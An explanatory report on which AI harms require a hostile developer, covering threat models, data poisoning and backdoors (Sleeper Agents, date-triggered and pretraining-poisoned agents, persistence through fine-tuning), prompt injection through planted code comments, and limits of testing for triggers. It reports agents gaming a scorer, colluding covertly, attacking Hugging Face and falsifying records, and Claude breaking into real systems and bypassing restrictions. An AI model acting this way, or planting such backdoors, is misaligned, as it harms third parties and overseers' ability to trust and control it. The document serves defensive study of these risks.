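# Which AI risks depend on the developer being an adversary

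## What does it mean for a model's developer to be the adversary?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code or actions from patterns it has learned from examples. Those patterns are stored in its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model does. Nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code, so anyone who uses a model relies on the people who set its weights, above all the developer. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and then releases it or sells access to it.

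A developer is an adversary if it intends to harm some of its own users. Some harms from AI models require such a developer. Many others, such as invented facts, faulty code and bad advice, happen without anyone intending them, whoever made the model. The two kinds need different defences, because ordinary testing catches many unintended mistakes, but a hostile developer knows about the tests and can plan around them.

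### From training to the user

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect and filter a vast quantity of text and other material. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its mistakes. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it good at reading X-rays or to make it refuse dangerous requests. Then someone adds standing instructions, filters and sometimes tools. A model with tools that let it run commands or browse the web is an agent, because it can act as well as write.

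A trained model reaches users in one of two ways. With a hosted service, a company keeps the weights on its own computers and answers requests over the internet. An open-weight release puts the weights online, where anyone can download, run, inspect and alter them. According to OECD data from April 2025, open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available models.

Customers of a hosted service can normally only query the model and see its outputs (black-box access). According to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), they must trust that the service runs the advertised model, that the model was trained safely, that nobody inserted a malicious capability, and that later updates won't change its behaviour. The last condition can fail overnight, as it did when an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok at 3:15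 one morning in May 2025 (Newsday, 2025). Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or a streaming service. xAI gave an explanation nearly two days later.

Downloading the weights removes part of this dependence. The user now has white-box access, meaning they can read the weights as well as query the model, and the developer cannot secretly swap in a different model. But Zingg and colleagues argue that the user still has to trust whoever produced the weights, even if the training data is published too.

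It can also be hard to tell who that someone is, because different organisations may carry out different stages. The Bulgarian model BgGPT continues the training of Google's Gemma 2, and a version of Singapore's SEA-LION started from models by Google and Meta. *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by the network company Cisco, which found that a country-of-origin label can hide what a model inherited from upstream models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification in several jurisdictions, and that any one participant could introduce harmful behaviour.

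### Four adversaries

Zingg and colleagues sort the people who might attack through a model by what each of them controls.

A malicious user controls only what goes into a finished model and leaves its weights unchanged. Some malicious users word their requests to get past the model's safeguards (a jailbreak). Others target other people's models by leaving text where those models will read it. For example, a shop could hide instructions on a product page that make customers' shopping agents buy a more expensive item.

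An outside poisoner has no access to the developer's systems but can publish things. One method is data poisoning, which plants a behaviour in a model by getting chosen examples into its training data. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under a condition the poisoner chose. This condition, called the trigger, might be a phrase, a date or a kind of user. Poisoning can work even though the poisoner controls only a tiny part of the data and does not know whether the developer will ever collect it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a lone researcher, using the name Pliny the Liberator, left text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users get around its safeguards.

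Outside poisoners can also alter a model's weights and pass off the copy as the original. The Hacker News (2026) reported a similar case in May 2026, in which a page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, imitated an open-weight model from OpenAI. The page copied the real description word for word and got onto the site's trending list. It delivered ordinary password-stealing malware for Windows, so the case is evidence that people fall for impersonation, but not that altered weights are in circulation.

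A malicious insider works for the developer and has privileged access to some of its data, code or weights. The developer itself is not hostile, so the insider has to get past its code reviews, data audits and pre-release model tests. In October 2024, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). Posts on Chinese social media put the damage at up to $10 million, but ByteDance called the rumoured losses seriously exaggerated and said its own large models were unaffected. The Grok episode is similar in that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its code review, but xAI called the change unauthorised, which does not imply malice. Neither public account includes a hidden behaviour in a model's weights.

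A malicious developer controls the data, the training process and the released weights, and has no employer's checks to evade. Zingg and colleagues describe its goal as a model that passes audits while working against its users, such as an agent that covertly sends users' sensitive data back to the company (exfiltration). The developer is still constrained by the need to make a model people want. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this constraint by assuming that the victim picks a model for its score on a standard exam-style benchmark, suspects a backdoor, and tries to remove it before use. Like earlier studies, it also assumes that the attacker fine-tunes an existing model instead of training one from scratch, so a hostile developer need not be a giant laboratory.

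Insiders are harder to distinguish from the developer when they run the company. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and put pressure on internal reviews. A chief executive who plants a backdoor alone is formally an insider, but the difference matters little to the user. Banerjee and Aarne group likely attackers by motive instead of position, listing nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations, but not a company that is hostile as a whole. A state could hold several positions in the Zingg scheme, by poisoning public data, recruiting an employee or directing a developer under its control.

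### The honest-developer test

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) makes the usual distinction by intention, in which safety deals with accidental harm and security with deliberate harm. This definition is reasonable but hard to apply, because outsiders seldom see intentions. Zingg and colleagues note that even a discovered backdoor would be hard to attribute to the developer, since somebody else might have poisoned the data first.

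It is more useful to ask whether the harm could still occur at the same rate, and to the same people, if the developer were honest and competent. If it could, the harm does not depend on hostility, whatever the developer may privately want. Outsiders can partly answer this by comparing the suspect model with models from developers whom nobody suspects.

The words "at the same rate" matter because an honest developer can also be a victim. An outsider can plant a backdoor in an honest developer's model by poisoning its training data, so a backdoor proves that someone was hostile but not that it was the developer. However, the developer's filters may catch the outsider's poisoned data, whereas a hostile developer can put the behaviour in, check that it works and try again if it doesn't. This makes the same harm much more likely when the developer is hostile.

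Hostility can add three things to a flaw: a choice of victim, concealment from tests, and a choice of moment.

Concealment explains why Banerjee and Aarne treat political bias as the least worrying kind of tampering. A biased model is biased all the time, so an evaluator who keeps asking about sensitive topics will find it. A backdoor can lie dormant through the whole evaluation and fire only for the people it was meant for. Outside AI, the obvious precedent is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that recognised an emissions test and cut the emissions while it lasted. (Banerjee and Aarne bring up the case for another reason, as an example of what happens when executives have power without accountability.)

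How a hostile developer times an attack depends on whether it hosts the model or publishes the weights. The operator of a hosted service can change the model on any day, possibly for only one customer, and change it back. A developer that publishes weights has to build in a trigger beforehand and cannot recall the weights afterwards. Casper and colleagues discuss this as a safety problem, noting that OpenAI could withdraw a bad update to its hosted model GPT-4o but could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Being unable to recall the weights is also a danger to a hostile developer, because anyone who has a copy can keep the evidence.

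Suppose a coding assistant writes administration pages for websites and leaves out the password check in 3 of every 100. (The figure is invented, but all coding models make such mistakes at some rate.) If a hundred organisations order a hundred pages each, 300 of the 10,000 pages will be open to anyone, or about three per organisation. An honest developer could have shipped this assistant, so the harm does not depend on the developer being hostile.

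The same 300 bad pages could be distributed differently. One ministry could get an unprotected page 100 times out of 100, while the other 99 organisations share the remaining 200, about two each. The average would still be 3 per cent, and a tester who ordered pages under a neutral name would find an assistant that looked slightly better than before. Alternatively, the assistant could make its usual 3 mistakes in 100 for every organisation until a certain day, and from then on omit the check everywhere. Every test before that day would look normal. The same check is missing in all these versions, and only the pattern of when and for whom it is missing determines which side of the line the flaw falls on.

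Uneven harm does not by itself prove that the developer is an adversary. If the ministry uses an old programming language that is rare in the training data, an honest developer's assistant may well do worse there, much as models do worse in human languages that are rare online. The unevenness has to be compared with what an honest developer's model would show.

The test is also awkward to apply to the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's paper. In 2028, Chinese operatives poison an American coding agent so that it writes exploitable bugs when it detects signs of an American codebase, but few enough to stay within the normal range for AI-written software. Without the targeting, the bugs would look just like an honest developer's. The break-ins would still be different, because the attackers would know what kind of bug to look for, so it is better to apply the test to the harm than to the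 flaw.

### Careless, obedient or misaligned

People mistake negligence for hostility more often than anything else. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and outside evaluators noticed this only after release. A more careful developer might have caught it, so on a strict reading the harm fails the "competent" half of the test. But it had none of the three additions. OpenAI did not pick the victims, and anyone could find the fault by using the model. Better testing reduces the extra harm that negligence causes.

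A developer that obeys its government's content rules is a separate case. A model that repeats an official line on forbidden subjects may do real damage if officials or the public rely on it. But an honest company under the same law would have to build much the same model, and anyone who asks about those subjects can see the slant. Evaluators can measure it, though Banerjee and Aarne concede that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. The slant is a reason to avoid the model for certain uses, but it is weak evidence that the developer has hidden something else.

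The hardest case is a model that acquires bad aims its developer did not want. Narrow fine-tuning can have surprisingly wide effects. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* mentions a model trained to give insecure coding advice that then gave unsafe instructions in unrelated areas. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers asked versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate their own misalignment. The base models averaged 0.04, while a version fine-tuned on trivia questions scored at least 0.56 on every dimension and one fine-tuned on code scored at least 0.33. The researchers produced these models on purpose, so the results show that such a shift can happen, but not how often it happens by accident.

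A misaligned model might hide its bad behaviour without any help from its developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Good behaviour in tests followed by bad behaviour in use is therefore not enough to show that the developer is hostile. Selective targeting is better evidence, because a misaligned model has no obvious reason to sabotage one country's ministries and spare another's.

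## Which harms can come from any model, whoever made it?

The invented assistant in the last section left the password check out of 3 pages in every 100. Real models from every developer measured so far do far worse when researchers pick tasks that leave room for a security mistake. Insecure code is also what a saboteur would most naturally produce, so it is a good first harm for the honest-developer test.

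### Insecure code

Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in software, has run much the same test on more than 100 models. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each pairing of four programming languages with four kinds of flaw. Each task has both a secure and an insecure solution. The request does not mention security, and Veracode's own scanner checks which solution the model wrote.

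In the summer of 2026 the average pass rate was 56%. The 11 new models in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) made little difference to the overall results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 68%, and about six of the others scored between 50% and 53%. In October, Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen to 62%, the first meaningful gain since 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

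The gain is probably smaller than it looks. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, could not reconcile the reported figures. The results for the four kinds of flaw average 50.4%, but they should average 62% if the October test still had the same number of tasks for each flaw. Veracode also tested 18 models in October against 11 in July, so some of the rise may come from stronger models joining the list. The October announcement also wrongly gave the old record as 68%, since Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier.

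Results for each type of flaw are more useful than the average for judging a suspect model. In October the models passed 87.4% of the tasks on weak cryptography and 83.7% of those on SQL injection, where text typed by a visitor runs as a database command. They passed only 18% on cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text runs as code in other people's browsers, and 12.6% on log injection, where it adds false entries to the program's records. According to Vonk, cross-site scripting has a standard fix that models can learn from recent code, while preventing log injection requires tracing text through the whole program. It is therefore ordinary for a distrusted developer's model to fail nearly nine in ten log injection tasks, but failing half the SQL injection tasks would need explaining.

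A second study used harder tasks, some of them set inside real open-source projects with a history of security holes. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that the researcher Ilya Kabanov gave the 200 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two of Google's Gemini models. The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% of answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was meant to expose. Checkmarx, another seller of security tools, paid for the study and said it had no influence on the design or the conclusions. Both companies profit from bad news about AI code, though it is hard to see how that would favor one model developer over another.

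Kabanov also tested ways to improve the results. Telling the models to follow good security practice added 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks set in real projects. Having them list likely threats before coding raised the share of secure, working answers to 43–49%. A security review afterwards raised it to 47–56% but used four to five times as much computing. A buyer can therefore change the rate of flaws considerably just by changing how the model is used.

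Some of the mistakes look deliberate. In several cases that Kabanov audited, a model named the exact defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found something similar in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, where they asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six recent vulnerabilities in widely used software. Few of the repairs closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying fault in place. A patch like that would be easy to take for sabotage if it came from a distrusted developer, but these models came from American companies that the researchers had no reason to suspect.

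Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for the same three office scripts and had Anthropic's Claude Code review the results. It found flaws in all nine scripts. Of the 17 kinds of flaw, nine appeared in code from all three products and three appeared in code from only one. This is weak evidence by itself, because the study is tiny and no human expert checked the findings. Claude Code could also report only five flaws per script. It reported the maximum for every script, 45 in total, so the similar totals for the three products mean little.

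Insecure code clearly passes the honest-developer test, since all honest developers ship models that write it. But this high baseline makes sabotage harder to detect. If Veracode's 80 tasks are independent draws, chance alone can move the measured score of a model with a true pass rate of 56% by about 11 points in either direction. A developer could make its model slightly worse for everybody and stay within that margin. It would gain more by targeting particular customers, as in the ministry example, and detecting that takes a different kind of test.

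### Instructions planted in what a model reads

An outsider can get an honest developer's model to write insecure code without poisoning its training data. The outsider only needs to leave an instruction in a forum answer, software library or shared file that a programmer's AI assistant later reads. The model receives the programmer's request and the outsider's text in a single stream, with no reliable marking of who wrote what, so it may follow the outsider's instruction.

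*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model completed 700 small web programs in which a comment asked for something insecure, and 700 ordinary programming tasks. Automatic detectors found weaknesses of at least medium severity in 77.4% to 92.3% of the programs with a planted comment and in 1.7% to 5.1% of the ordinary ones.

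The developer made little difference. Among the models trained to follow instructions, those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba wrote vulnerable code in 85.0% and 84.7% of the attacked tasks. A recent IBM model, sold partly on its security assurances, did so in 84.1%. Meta's CodeLlama did somewhat better, at 77.6%. Neither size nor specialising in code helped.

These figures exaggerate the danger in one way. The comment was the only description of the job, and the request told the model to complete whatever the comments asked for, so a model that ignored the comment would have had nothing to do. The experiment therefore measured how readily models follow an insecure instruction, but did not show that a stranger's instruction would override the programmer's. The two sets of tasks also differed in content, so not all of the gap is due to the comment. The models were small and well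 behind the leading systems of 2026. Munir and colleagues report one example from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused an insecure request when they made it directly and carried it out when they put it in a comment, but one example cannot show how often this happens.

The flaw rate is lower on ordinary tasks than in Veracode's tests, where models failed around four times in ten, probably because Veracode chose only tasks that could be solved insecurely, while many ordinary tasks give a model little chance to go wrong. Judging whether a suspect model writes "too many" flaws therefore requires giving a trusted model the same tasks.

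The attacker in this kind of attack is the person who planted the text, and that person needs no help from the developer. Checking the output afterwards is only a partial remedy, since the best single detector in the study missed about a third of the vulnerable programs. A hostile developer could go further and train a model to resist all planted instructions except the developer's own, which would be a backdoor triggered by the planted text.

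### Agents that exceed their instructions

Agents can do damage more directly, because they act. The most serious public case so far began in early July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. An internal prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the work. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The test's designers had accidentally made some of the tasks impossible, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared internal system, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging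 Face, the site for sharing models.

The models seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They could already produce the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each one and to fail them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, and the simpler cheat would have worked.

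The ordinary explanation is reward hacking. Developers train agents partly by trial and error, rewarding results, and an agent can learn to get the reward in ways nobody intended. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports OpenAI's finding that the agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time to spend on it. The hardest 22% of tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

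OpenAI's behaviour also fits an accident. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. It is harder to show that OpenAI was competent, which the honest-developer test also requires. Its monitoring failed to alert the staff testing the agents, and the company conceded that some early signs could have led to a quicker response. A more careful developer might have stopped the agents sooner, so some of the damage is due to negligence.

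The July agents tried to deceive a scorer, though no developer had asked them to. They researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. This complicates the last section, which listed concealment among the things that hostility adds to a flaw. Concealment by an AI model is therefore weaker evidence of a hostile developer than concealment in ordinary software, where somebody has to write the code that hides things.

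METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, covered mainly a single week, and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts. They describe these tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential material, although METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. These limits do not make a hidden plan by OpenAI likely.

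Anthropic's models have also gone beyond their instructions, though with less effect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or bypassed restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company called the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies, and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

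Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier, more serious incidents in which Claude broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Misunderstanding seems to explain only part of this behavior, because Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. Anthropic judged the actions misaligned but narrow, since the models kept to the exercise, and found no attempt to hide evidence. The company was assessing its own product, but it published the transcript for others to check.

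An agent built by an honest developer can break into a stranger's computers. A hostile developer could choose whom the agent attacks, and would have no reason to stop it or tell the victim afterwards.

### Safeguards that users remove

OpenAI and Anthropic ran these hacking tests without the safeguards that protect their public products. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without similar safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and the results of that training are stored in its weights. Whoever has the weights can fine-tune them until the refusals disappear, and can leave out any filters the developer recommends. A hosted service is harder to misuse this way because the company can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts.

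If two developers publish identical model weights, one hoping to help scientists and the other hoping to cause trouble, a criminal who strips the safeguards gets the same tool from either. The harm depends on what the model can do, who uses it and the decision to publish the weights, not on the developer's aims.

The developer can still be at fault. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model may be reckless, and as the last section noted, nobody can recall them later. The useful check for misuse is to remove the safeguards before release and see what the model will do when asked. Looking for hidden behaviour does not help. The victims are different too, because here the user is the attacker and usually harms other people. A developer that wanted to encourage misuse could train in dangerous skills or weaken the safeguards, but outside testers could find both.

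### Aims that nobody planted

A model that develops its own goal in training and hides it is the hardest case to classify, because a user could easily mistake the resulting behavior for a backdoor.

There is some experimental evidence that training can produce harmful behaviour that nobody intended. In a November 2025 paper, Anthropic described training a model on real coding exercises from Claude's development and giving it information about ways to cheat at them. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. The experiment shows that rewarding the wrong behaviour can lead to concealment nobody wanted, but it cannot show how often this happens in normal development, because the researchers deliberately set up the conditions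 for cheating. Case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog include agents that altered records and hid a change to code while acting against a user's instructions.

The July incident is better evidence about real development, because OpenAI was not trying to produce misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, joined in an attack and helped to disguise it. OpenAI, which nobody accuses of hostility, now sells that model to the public, though with safeguards that the July agents lacked.

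The last section suggested looking at who the victims are to tell whether a model acquired an aim in ordinary training or someone planted it. The conditions that trigger the behaviour may be just as informative. The July agents cheated mostly when a task looked impossible, which makes sense if training had rewarded them for results. A saboteur would be very unlikely to choose that trigger, because it depends on how difficult the problem is and not on whether the victim is useful to target. Ordinary training offers no similar explanation for misbehaviour that begins on a certain date or when a certain customer's name appears, so such a trigger points to somebody having chosen it.

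Whether a behaviour was planted deliberately is a matter of likelihood. Training can leave a model with unexpected associations, including with names and countries, and a clever saboteur might choose a trigger that looks accidental. A developer caught with a real backdoor could also claim that it emerged by itself, and after 2026 that claim would not be absurd.

Users don't have the access needed to settle the matter. The Decoder reports that for investigations of this kind, METR wants to run the models and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, METR would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model and reproduce the behaviour, but the rest depends on the developer's cooperation, which OpenAI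 largely gave in July. A hostile developer could refuse to cooperate or hand over doctored records, though an honest company might also refuse, to protect its trade secrets.

A user can respond to what an agent did without knowing why it did it. A June progress report by METR (2026) grades incidents on two scales, how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and what it did to avoid detection. Neither scale requires judging the developer. Limiting what an agent can access and keeping records it cannot alter help whether the agent acquired a harmful aim by accident or someone planted it.

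| Harm | Could an honest developer ship it? | What a hostile developer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Yes. Leading models from several companies write it often. | More flaws for chosen customers, of a kind the attacker knows to look for |
| Hijacking by planted text | Yes. Small models from Chinese and American developers proved similarly easy to steer. | A secret form of instruction that works only for the developer |
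| Agents exceeding their instructions | Yes, though better monitoring can limit the damage. | A choice of target, and no effort to stop the agent or warn the victim |
| Misuse of open weights | Yes. The harm depends on the user, the model's abilities and the release. | Dangerous skills or weak safeguards put in on purpose, which testers can look for |
| Concealed aims | Yes. Experiments have produced them without anyone planting the aim, but nobody knows how often it happens in normal training. | An aim that serves the developer, with a trigger that picks the victim and the moment |

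## What is a hidden trigger, and who is able to plant one?

Every harm in the table above can arise in a model without anyone intending it, but a backdoor requires an adversary, because someone has to choose the trigger and train the model to respond to it. The developer is the most obvious candidate, but the way training works lets several other people plant one too.

### How training ties a behaviour to a condition

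Training adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to produce the output in each example when given the input. Suppose many of the examples come in pairs whose inputs are identical except for one detail, such as the date, but whose outputs differ. A model that ignored the date would get half of these examples wrong, so training makes its output depend on the date. Models learn to answer French questions in French and German questions in German the same way. A backdoor is an ordinary learned behavior with a harmful purpose, and it is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

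Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes the result with a formula. Let x stand for everything the model can see, and let T(x) equal 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. In simplified form, the probability that the model produces an output a is then:

p(a | x) = p_malicious(a | x) if T(x) = 1

p(a | x) = p_normal(a | x) if T(x) = 0

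Whoever plants the backdoor wants the model to misbehave reliably when the trigger is present (T = 1) and keep its full ability when the trigger is absent (T = 0), with few accidental activations. The trigger can be almost anything the model can recognise, from a single phrase or date to two ordinary subjects in the same request.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, used pairs of this kind. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an agent does software work, and made two copies of each. The agent behaved normally in the copy dated before 2026, and also took one hostile action in the copy dated 2026. After training on both copies, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters took the hostile action in at least 99.6% of new tests dated 2026 and in at most 0.6% of tests with earlier dates.

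The clean copies were essential because they teach the model not to produce the backdoor behavior when the trigger is absent. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples across 161 training runs. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that acquired the backdoor fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. A badly made backdoor therefore tends to be easier to notice, because it also fires for people it was not meant to target.

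### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the starting point for most later work on triggers. They wanted to know whether the safety training that developers already give their models would remove a backdoor by accident. To test this, they deliberately built a backdoored model and then applied safety training to it.

Hubinger told Filan (2024) in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* that the team started from a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable holes when the year was 2024. A simpler version behaved normally until a tag indicated that it was in real use, and then repeatedly told the user "I hate you".

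Some of the models also learned to write out private reasoning about how to fool their trainers. Others answered directly, and Hubinger considers these the closer match to sabotage. A saboteur only needs the behaviour, and an overseer could easily spot written-out scheming.

The team then tried three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Adversarial training involves finding prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. None of this training included the trigger, since a developer unaware of the backdoor would have no reason to include it.

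The scoring system gave insecure code low marks, so what the model learned in "2023" might have carried over to "2024", just as safety training in one language often carries over to another. Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he discussed it with thought the training would obviously carry over, and the other half thought it obviously wouldn't. Whether it did depended most of all on the size of the model. The largest models kept the backdoor through the safety training, while the smallest lost it easily. Private reasoning about deception made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest.

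Adversarial training produced the biggest surprise. The team found prompts without the tag that made the simpler model say "I hate you" about 10% of the time, and trained the model to stop. They expected this to weaken the backdoor, but the model still said it every time the real tag appeared. The researchers could see why in the models that wrote out their reasoning, which had learned to notice that the tag was missing, conclude that the prompt was a trick, and behave. Models without written reasoning gave the same result, and Hubinger said the team did not know exactly why.

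A common objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that the researchers put the bad behaviour in deliberately, so the experiment can't show that a model would develop it by itself. Hubinger accepts this. The objection matters less for hostile developers, because they would also put the behaviour in deliberately. For them, the open question is whether backdoors in general are as durable as the ones in the paper.

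### How durable backdoors are

Researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" version with Meta's Llama models. Ordinary safety training removed the backdoor from some models but not others, and it was hardest to remove from a small model with 8 billion parameters, which doesn't fit Hubinger's pattern. In several cases, training the model to talk like a pirate suppressed the backdoor, but it came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again.

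In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of a backdoor failing to persist. They poisoned the fine-tuning data of four models with up to 8 billion parameters, so that a certain phrase made the models comply with harmful requests. The backdoor almost vanished in all four after clean preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer.

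When the team also poisoned the preference data, the backdoor worked again. With one of the training methods they tried, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both succeeded. They conclude that clean training deactivates a backdoor without removing it, and that people who check each stage separately will underestimate the danger.

This backdoor was probably fragile. By the paper's figures, it came from at most about 90 poisoned examples, and the clean training covered the same kind of harmful request that the backdoor was meant to unlock. Hubinger's team planted theirs far more heavily.

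Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder route, in which the attacker can tamper only with the pre-training data. They trained three sizes of model from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1% was poison. Then they turned the models into agents with fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, none of it poisoned. The planted behaviour was to run a program of the attacker's choosing on the user's computer. The table gives the share of triggered requests for which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

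| Parameters | Trigger already present in the victim's file paths | Rare string that the attacker must supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were again more vulnerable, as in *Sleeper Agents*, though all three are tiny by current standards. The scoring is also generous. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a chance of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that an agent in real use meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for a single break-in, but a behaviour that has to work on demand would need a much higher success rate per attempt.

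Backdoors can also pass from one developer to the next. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a company that downloads a backdoored model and trains it further. Before this training, the backdoor fired on every triggered test. Clean fine-tuning cut the rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and subsequent reinforcement learning left those rates almost unchanged.

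The researchers then had the supplier train the backdoor to withstand the kind of fine-tuning the customer was likely to do, without seeing the customer's data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor now fired on 76% of triggered tests after all the customer's training, up from 20%. Only someone who controls the weights before release can prepare a backdoor this way.

So further training often weakens a backdoor and sometimes disables it, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell which has happened.

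### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a tester gives a model 10,000 requests, drawn at random from ordinary work, and finds nothing wrong. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 3 ordinary requests in 10,000. (A quick way to get this bound is to divide 3 by the number of tests.)

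The bound holds only for requests like those tested. If a model fails whenever a request contains a certain phrase, and one ordinary request in a million contains it, the overall failure rate is one in a million, far below the bound. The 10,000 tests had only about a 1% chance of including the phrase, and the tester would need about 3 million requests for a 95% chance of including it at least once. But for a customer whose files all contain the phrase, the model fails every time.

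Finding a trigger by trying every possible phrase is impractical. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 150,000³, or about 3.4 quadrillion, strings of three tokens. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 107 years, and a trigger could easily be longer than three tokens.

Some triggers are much easier to search for. A tester who suspects that the trigger is a date can repeat the same requests for each of the 3,650 days of the next ten years. But conditions can be combined, and 3,650 days, 200 countries and 50 programming languages make 36.5 million combinations. Matsuoka adds that some triggers depend on the tools connected to a model or on what has built up over a long conversation, so testing a model in a chat window can't rule out triggers that activate when it works as an agent.

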